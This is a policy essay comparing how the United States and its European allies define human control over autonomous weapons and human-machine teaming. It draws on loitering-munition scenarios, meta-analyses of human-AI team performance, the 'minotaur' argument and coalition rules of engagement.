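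Months earlier, engineers decided what counts as a match, and lawyers reviewed the weapon. At 09:30 the commander chose the weapon, the area, the type of target and the time limit, and judged the danger to civilians. Nobody chose that particular vehicle. Whether Germany and the Netherlands would call the strike controlled depends on what happens after launch:

| After launch | Germany | The Netherlands |
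|---|---|---|
| An operator sees the vehicle on video and approves the dive | Controlled | Controlled, if the operator is properly informed |
| The munition chooses, and an operator watches and can stop it | Controlled | Controlled, if the operator understands the situation well enough to intervene |
| The munition chooses, and nobody can stop it | Probably controlled, because a commander released it for a set area and time | Controlled under the 2015 advice if the limits are tight enough; unclear under the 2022 advice |
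| The munition changes its own target type and attacks a fuel truck | Probably not controlled | Not controlled |

The third row matters most because a munition launched under an operator's supervision falls into it when the enemy jams the link. For Germany, the verdict is based on the Army's 2019 paper, since the government's later answer does not establish whether control before launch is enough. For the Netherlands, the 2022 scale would rule out the strike, but the treatment of the Harpy would allow it.

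### When the facts change after launch

Opponents of the wider-loop argument object that a decision at 09:30 cannot take account of what happens at 10:15. By then the vehicles' crews may have surrendered, or fleeing families may have stopped beside the vehicles. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and campaigners, wanted commanders to be able to notice such changes and abort the attack. The British group Article 36 similarly wanted people to control each individual attack. The law of armed conflict supports this objection to some extent, because it requires forces to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one, which cannot happen if nobody is watching.

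The Dutch councils replied in 2015 that people had fought without perfect, up-to-date knowledge of their targets "since the invention of the catapult". Only modern weapons let anyone redirect or abort an attack in flight, so the ability to do so cannot be a condition for all lawful use of force. That is a fair answer to anyone who demands perfect knowledge. However, the munition in the example strikes 50 minutes after the decision, at a place the commander did not pick, while a catapult's stone lands within seconds, roughly where its crew aimed it.

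Their better reply was that commanders can limit how much the facts can change. AIV and CAVV accepted Article 36's point that the risk to civilians grows with the length and area of the search, the breadth of the target description and the number of people and objects that might match it. Suppose a civilian vehicle that the software would mistake for a target enters each ten square kilometres of the forest every five hours. A 45-minute search of 24 square kilometres would encounter an average of 0.36 such vehicles, or about one every three missions. Cutting the search to 15 minutes and six square kilometres would reduce the average to 0.03, or about one every 33 missions.

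These tighter limits make the attack harder. If the scouts know only that the air defences are somewhere in the 24 square kilometres, a search of six square kilometres has about a one in four chance of covering the right part. The commander would need better reconnaissance or more munitions. Tight limits also do not protect a crew that surrenders in the first five minutes.

By 2022 AIV and CAVV had moved somewhat closer to their critics' position. They advised that a weapon should switch itself off if it is used for longer or over a larger area than planned, and that operators should be able to monitor it remotely and intervene, especially when it may kill. They also reasoned that the more autonomous a weapon is, the earlier in the process people need to exercise control. Early control covers the period when the weapon has lost its link to its operators, while monitoring covers the rest.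 A cautious commander could combine the two by letting the munition search alone but requiring it to abandon the mission if it loses the link before finding a target.

German and Dutch officers may have to settle such details together if they share sensors and weapons. Oktenli (2026) proposes in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question* that each ally state its threshold for autonomous attacks in machine-readable form, and that a shared system apply the strictest one and record which it used. If the Dutch limit were 15 minutes and the German limit 45, the munition would stop after 15. This works for limits on time and area, but software cannot compare one country's "effective human control" with another's "meaningful human control" until both governments put figures on their standards.

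## How the allied concepts compare with the centaur idea

American officials used the centaur idea to claim that a person and a machine together fight better than either alone, and that the person stays in charge. Britain, NATO and their continental allies accepted both claims in some form, but attached different conditions to them. The table is simplified, because several governments have published more than one position.

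| Case | Term used | Partner or tool? | Where the human decides | Claimed benefit | Force of the documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Human-machine collaboration and combat teaming | Partner, with the human as the head | "Appropriate" judgment, which can come before launch | A restored military lead | Speeches set out the idea; a binding directive governs weapons |
| United Kingdom | Human-machine teaming | A tool that may become a teammate | In real time, or through limits set beforehand | More fighting power without more soldiers | Non-binding concept; binding policy and rules |
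| NATO strategies | Human-machine teaming, in passing | Not specified | Each ally decides | Faster adoption of AI | Political commitments |
| NATO research | Human-autonomy teaming | Partner that communicates both ways | Wherever people can make an informed choice in time | Better cooperation and control | Scientific advice |
| France | Man-machine teaming | Tool, according to the ethics committee | A commander sets limits that the weapon cannot change | Combat aircraft that France can build itself | Industrial study and ethical advice, partly adopted as policy |
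| Germany | "Effective human control" | Mostly a tool | A commander releases weapons for an area and a time | Speed in intense fighting | Army position paper; government statements |
| Netherlands | "Meaningful human control" | Tool that "does not make any decisions" | In the wider targeting process | More combat power at less risk to soldiers | Expert advice; ministers' replies |

The five governments differ less in the column on human decisions than their political language would lead readers to expect. All of them accept, or seem to accept, that people can sometimes exercise enough control before launch. The Dutch position is the least certain, because the government's advisers have given two incompatible classifications of weapons that nobody can recall after launch.

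### What the allies kept, changed and dropped

The allies kept the idea of complementary strengths, with machines supplying speed and calculation and people supplying context. They also kept responsibility with humans, and France and the Netherlands stated more firmly than Robert Work had that a weapon is an object and cannot bear it.

The allied concepts gave trust, testing and law more prominence than the centaur idea did. Work's speeches were mainly about what teams would be able to do, whereas DCDC, the think tank behind the UK's 2018 concept note, treated trust as a limit on what teams could do. NATO put its principles at the front of its first AI strategy. The contrast is partly an effect of comparing speeches with policies, though, because American officials described the expected capabilities and the safeguards in separate documents, while the allies tended to put them together. The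 Pentagon had issued its rules on testing and legal review in 2012, two years before it announced the Third Offset.

The allies mostly dropped the centaur label. In the United States it covered almost every kind of human-machine teaming. Macak and Jensen's *Your Grandfather’s Manned-Unmanned Teaming* (2017) described the offset strategy's various kinds of teaming and collaboration as "manifestations of a centaur". American officers still use the label, as Alexander's *Conscientious Centaurs* (2025) shows. The allies also gave up the offset rationale and wanted teams for their own reasons. Britain was short of soldiers, France wanted to protect its aircraft industry, and NATO needed equipment from many countries to work together.

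Some of the American influence is documented, since DCDC's note cites American sources. NATO's six principles resemble the Pentagon's five so closely, and appeared so soon after them, that borrowing is the obvious explanation. The allies also borrowed from each other, as the Dutch advisers did from the French ethics committee.

Other similarities are weaker evidence of copying. Germany's "space-time windows", the French conditions, the British policy and the American directive all let a commander set limits on area and time in advance. Each country could have arrived at this independently, because when an enemy jams radio links, any army must either rely on limits set beforehand or have a weapon that stops working.

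### Collaboration and teaming

The offset rationale survived outside government. In *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming*, a policy guide from the British institute RUSI and the American non-profit Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues (2024) urged Britain and the United States to use teaming as part of an offset strategy. They warned that the West would have no lasting technological lead over China in AI. They expected its advantage to come from armed forces that trust junior people to adapt, which they thought authoritarian rivals would struggle to copy. Their argument is close to the one that made the centaur idea attractive in 2015.

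Kaushal and colleagues also separated two terms that official papers often merge. *Human-machine collaboration* improves how cognitive tasks are done, especially decision-making. *Human-machine teaming* carries out a wider range of tasks in physical space and involves a feedback loop that changes the behaviour of both sides. Their example is a drone in contested airspace. The operator's rules limit what the drone does, and the drone's classification of targets changes what the operator does next. An artillery piece, by contrast, is only a tool, because it does what its crew expects and produces no information they must take into account.

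The split between thinking and acting resembles Work's distinction between collaboration and combat teaming. The feedback test is newer, but it is easy to meet. A radar that labels contacts by itself would pass, since its labels change what the operator does and the operator's settings change the labels, yet few sailors would call it a teammate. The test also fits some headquarters software better than some robots, because a planning program that revises its plan after an officer objects has more feedback than a supply robot following a marked route.

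Other analysts define teaming differently. Nurkin and Siegel (2023), in *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming*, wanted the Pentagon to count the use of software with no physical form as teaming, since most human contact with AI is with such software. In *What, Why and When*, a Geneva Centre for Security Policy study, Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto (2024) questioned the word "team" itself. Ladetto suggested in the preface that "interaction" or "use" might be better, because people expect solidarity and shared values from a team. Romansky (2026) argues in *The lack of a shared lexicon is undermining responsible AI-military integration* that governments, armed forces and companies still lack common definitions and data.

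The definition of "teaming" affects what counts as evidence. If the term includes staff software, laboratory studies of people taking advice from AI are directly relevant. If it covers only crews and robots, there is much less evidence.

### Whether the team beats its parts

Kaushal and colleagues wrote that interdependent teams can outperform both people and machines working alone. They based their guide on three workshops, a literature review and consultations with experts, none of which tested that claim. Psychologists and management researchers have tested it many times, though mostly outside the armed forces.

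*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed the 370 results as Hedges' g, which measures the gap between two groups in standard deviations. The combinations scored 0.64 higher than people alone, enough to lift an average person to about the 74th percentile of unaided people if scores follow a bell curve. But they scored 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

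The average hides large differences:

| Results included | Combination compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All results | −0.23 |
| Decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating content, such as text or images | +0.19, which may be chance |
| People were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The AI was better than people | −0.54 |

Two tasks from one set of experiments show how the outcomes in the last two rows can arise. People spotted fake hotel reviews 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. On pictures of birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own opinion.

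If the person and the machine made mistakes independently, at least one of them would be right on about 88 per cent of the reviews and 95 per cent of the birds. Someone who always knew whether to trust their own answer or the machine's would get those scores. The bird-watchers came within five points of that maximum, and the review-readers fell 19 points short. The machine's advice was equally accurate in both cases, so the difference lay mostly in how well people used it.

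Newer AI has not removed the problem. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers by 26 October. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few researchers had tested the AI by itself. The team checked 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some entries may be wrong. However, the pattern matches that of 2024, and the two sets of studies barely overlap.

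Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled separate parts of a task. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments had fixed such a division in advance, too few to tell whether it helped. The newer association is stronger, but other features of those experiments might explain it. The association also fits DCDC's advice to design the whole job before deciding who does what.

The other sign concerns learning and comes from a re-examination of the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026). In a typical study, people did about 30 tasks in one session, without practice, and never found out whether their answers were right. When people saw both the AI's explanations and the correct answers, the human–AI combination scored 0.30 higher than the better of the two alone,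 though that estimate is uncertain. When they saw explanations but not answers, it scored 0.31 lower. None of the studies deliberately varied feedback, so this is a correlation.

#### How far this applies to combat

In more than 95 per cent of the human-AI combinations in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final choice after seeing the AI's output. An officer who approves targets from a ranked list does the same. The arrangement that governments favour for legal and moral reasons therefore tends to perform worse than the AI alone when the AI is better at the task than the person. As the software improves, this will apply to more military tasks.

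Armed forces are often not allowed to use a machine alone. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that comparing teams with unaided people is useful where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, and teams do well on that comparison. The experiments also measured average performance on tasks such as sorting images, whereas a commander may accept a slightly lower average to avoid a disastrous strike.

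The largest difference from the centaur idea is that the allied concepts involve an enemy who may deceive the software. Suppose software identifies vehicles correctly 95 per cent of the time, and an officer who reviews its labels lowers this to 92 per cent by overruling some correct ones. Suppose also that on one day in five the enemy fools the software, and its accuracy falls to 50 per cent, but the officer's review keeps the team's accuracy at 82 per cent. Over time the software alone would average 86 per cent and the team 90 per cent. An experiment without deception would show only the three-point loss, and its results would favour removing the officer.

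The work on feedback is less encouraging for combat. Berger and colleagues note that late or unreliable feedback obstructs learning. An officer who mistakenly rejects a real missile launcher may find out when it fires, but may never learn that an approved strike hit the wrong truck. Exercises could supply the missing feedback if instructors show officers the right answer for each target as well as a final score.

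### Minotaurs

If people sometimes make a good machine perform worse, armies will be tempted to let the machine direct the people. Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, expect this to happen. They call such a team a minotaur, after the creature with a bull's head on a human body. They were replying to the American analyst Paul Scharre, who coined the term "centaur warfighting".

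They argue that AI has become good at mental work such as ranking targets and planning routes, while robots still struggle with mud, stairs and ammunition boxes. This makes it easier to replace people who make decisions than people who do physical work. Their example is Amazon's warehouses, where software stores goods wherever it is most efficient and workers can find them only by following handheld devices.

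In battle, automation bias would have the same effect. Soldiers would at first treat the software's suggestions as advice. Once it had proved reliable, and could draw on drone and satellite data that they could not see, ignoring it would put their comrades at risk. Eventually the advice would have the force of orders. Sparrow and Henschke think armies would have moral reasons to accept this, because faster and better coordination could prevent friendly fire and save soldiers' lives. They also suspect that some supposed centaurs are already minotaurs. Scharre's model case of a centaur was an American gun that shoots down rockets and mortar shells, with an operator authorising each engagement. They argue that the machine is in charge if the operator almost never refuses.

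Sparrow and Henschke take the moral objections seriously. One, drawing on Immanuel Kant, is that a machine cannot respect the people it sends to die and so treats them merely as means. But human commanders also send soldiers to their deaths for larger purposes, and soldiers accept this when they enlist. The remaining objection is an intuition that putting people under machines ranks the machines above them. Sparrow and Henschke do not dismiss this intuition, but they doubt it would outweigh victory and lives saved.

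Whether people are in charge of a human-machine team depends on where one draws the boundary of the team. A gun crew has long fired at map positions sent by a distant headquarters, without being able to check them. If software calculates the positions, the crew's work hardly changes. Human control then depends on who at the headquarters set the goals, who can change them, and who answers for a mistake. An officer there can command a system that directs soldiers, just as a logistics manager can be responsible for software that directs drivers. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025), a Canadian policy brief, similarly describes agency as shared between people and machines along a spectrum.

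This reply works only if the officer at the top actually makes the choice. If that officer also approves whatever the software ranks first, no human is in charge at any level, however widely the boundary is drawn. In that case, the minotaur argument extends DCDC's warning about illusory decisions to a whole army. It also exposes a gap in allied policy, because the public rules deal mainly with who approves an attack on the enemy and much less with software that sends a soldier down a particular street.

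The argument is less secure as a forecast. Sparrow and Henschke pointed to reports that Ukraine was using software to assign targets to artillery, but no trial has shown that minotaur units beat centaur units. Robots may also catch up with people at physical work. In the border zone that NATO plans for its eastern flank, machines would carry loads and take losses in place of soldiers, as well as doing much of the cognitive work, with people further back. Sparrow would not hand over every decision to AI. In a later discussion with the army researcher Paul Lushenko, published as *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, he said that an order such as "Win this war" was the wrong level of decision to give to AI.

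### One network, several sets of rules

The centaur idea assumes a single human decision-maker, but a NATO force has many. *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020) warned that AI could strain allied decisions about using force by leaving leaders less time. Oktenli described the problem more precisely in August 2026. Suppose three allies share a network of sensors and weapons. The first requires a person to authorise every attack. The second lets machines attack within an approved area. The third treats the same attack as routine self-defence that needs no specific permission. If a sensor belonging to the first ally detects a vehicle and a weapon belonging to the second destroys it 15 seconds later, the first ally has helped carry out an attack that its own rules forbid.

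Oktenli identified three parties who could be held responsible: the country that owned the weapon, the country whose data led to the attack, and the commander whose settings determined when the network could fire. Nobody has decided in advance which of them it would be. Traditionally, a multinational commander would be responsible, but NATO's targeting process gives that commander a series of deliberate decisions, and fast autonomous systems are meant to act faster than such a process allows.

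The proposed default is the strictest rule any participant has declared. Under the scheme in Geopolitical Monitor's *A Question no Data Standard can Answer*, each country would list its levels of autonomy, such as "defensive interception only" or "supervised attack", with the conditions and legal basis for each. Software would match the levels across countries and calculate a "coalition floor", the most conservative level that applies. No ally would then be drawn into an attack it had prohibited.

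The cost in speed depends on the target. Suppose the strictest ally requires an officer's approval, which takes 40 seconds, and an interceptor must launch at least 20 seconds before impact:

| Incoming weapon, detected 15 km away | Time to impact | Time available to decide | Result with a 40-second approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile at 300 metres a second | 50 seconds | 30 seconds | Too late |
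| One drone at 50 metres a second | 300 seconds | 280 seconds | In time |
| Ten such drones together | 300 seconds | 280 seconds | In time for seven |

The strictest rule does no significant harm in the case of a single drone, but in the case of the missile it could lead to the loss of a ship, including one whose own government would have allowed automatic fire. Holding fire is a safe default only when delay is less dangerous than a mistake. An article from the Modern War Institute, at the US Military Academy, recommends that systems stop when authorisation for an irreversible action is missing. That is good advice for a strike on a parked vehicle but poor advice for a ship under attack, which could be hit while its systems wait for authorisation.

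Taking the stricter of two allies' rules on each point can produce a combination that neither government chose. For example, one ally may require approval for each shot but set no time limit, while another allows automatic fire for only 15 minutes. A new member can also only tighten the common rule, so permissive allies would have a reason to leave cautious ones off the network.

Allies also face a difficult choice about what to keep secret. In Global Security Review's *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* (2026), Oktenli proposed that allies publish their rules and agree a common procedure for halting any ally's machines. He also warned that an enemy could exploit visible differences by staging provocations that one country's machines would respond to and another's would not. Publishing detailed thresholds would help an enemy do this, so allies could share the details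 with each other and publish only the principles.

Allies would avoid much of the delay if they agreed separate rules for different kinds of target before an operation. Britain, France and the Netherlands already accept automatic fire against incoming missiles in some form, so a common rule for missile defence might allow quite fast responses. Another Modern War Institute article points out that lawyers need not work at machine speed, because they can examine in advance the conditions under which a system may fire. The strictest rule could then apply to attacks on vehicles and people on the ground, where waiting usually lets a target escape rather than putting a ship at risk. Nobody has settled how to do this in practice. Air University's *Autonomous Systems, National ROE, and Legal Frameworks in Coalition Mosaic Warfare* still lists how to reconcile national rules "without degrading tactical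 agility" as a research question for American officers.

### Control or judgment

Allies would need to agree on terminology before they could write a common rule. NATO's researchers and many governments use "meaningful human control", but the United States rejects that phrase and requires "appropriate levels of human judgment".

The American wording is defensible because manual control is not valuable in itself. A missile that steers itself may hit the right building more reliably than one that a frightened operator steers. On this view, what matters is that people decide sensibly about using force. The case for "control" is that a sensible decision is not enough if the weapon then does something else, or if the person never had the information to decide well.

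For many weapons, the two standards lead to the same result. A commander who knows an area well and sends a munition to search it for ten minutes has exercised judgment, and may also have meaningful control under the NATO researchers' definition. The standards are more likely to differ when an officer approves a target after software has hidden the contrary evidence. The officer lacks control under the researchers' definition, but whether the approval meets the American standard depends on what the Pentagon considers appropriate.

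The dispute is over whether there should be a minimum that outsiders can hold a government to. The word "appropriate" lets the government decide what is enough, and an undefined "meaningful" does much the same. America and Europe are not simply on opposite sides, since British and French policy also relies on what is "appropriate", and the Dutch government has left "meaningful" undefined.

Governments now have a chance to settle this. In November 2026, after years of UN talks in Geneva, they decided to start drafting international rules for autonomous weapons. They have not agreed whether the rules will be legally binding, and both the United States and Russia have resisted binding ones.

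The drafters could avoid the dispute over "control" and "judgment" by requiring commanders to set the type of target, the area and the duration before launch. The Dutch government has already accepted these limits as a good basis for rules, and similar ones appear in British, French, German and American texts. The drafters' definition of an autonomous weapon may matter even more. If it covers any weapon that selects and attacks targets without human intervention, Britain, France and Germany could no longer satisfy the rules by renouncing weapons that nobody wants to build.

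A common minimum would also give allied networks the same baseline regardless of who has joined. But if European allies accept binding limits and the United States does not, the differences within NATO will grow. A European force that buys American weapons might then have to run them on stricter settings than the American unit beside it.
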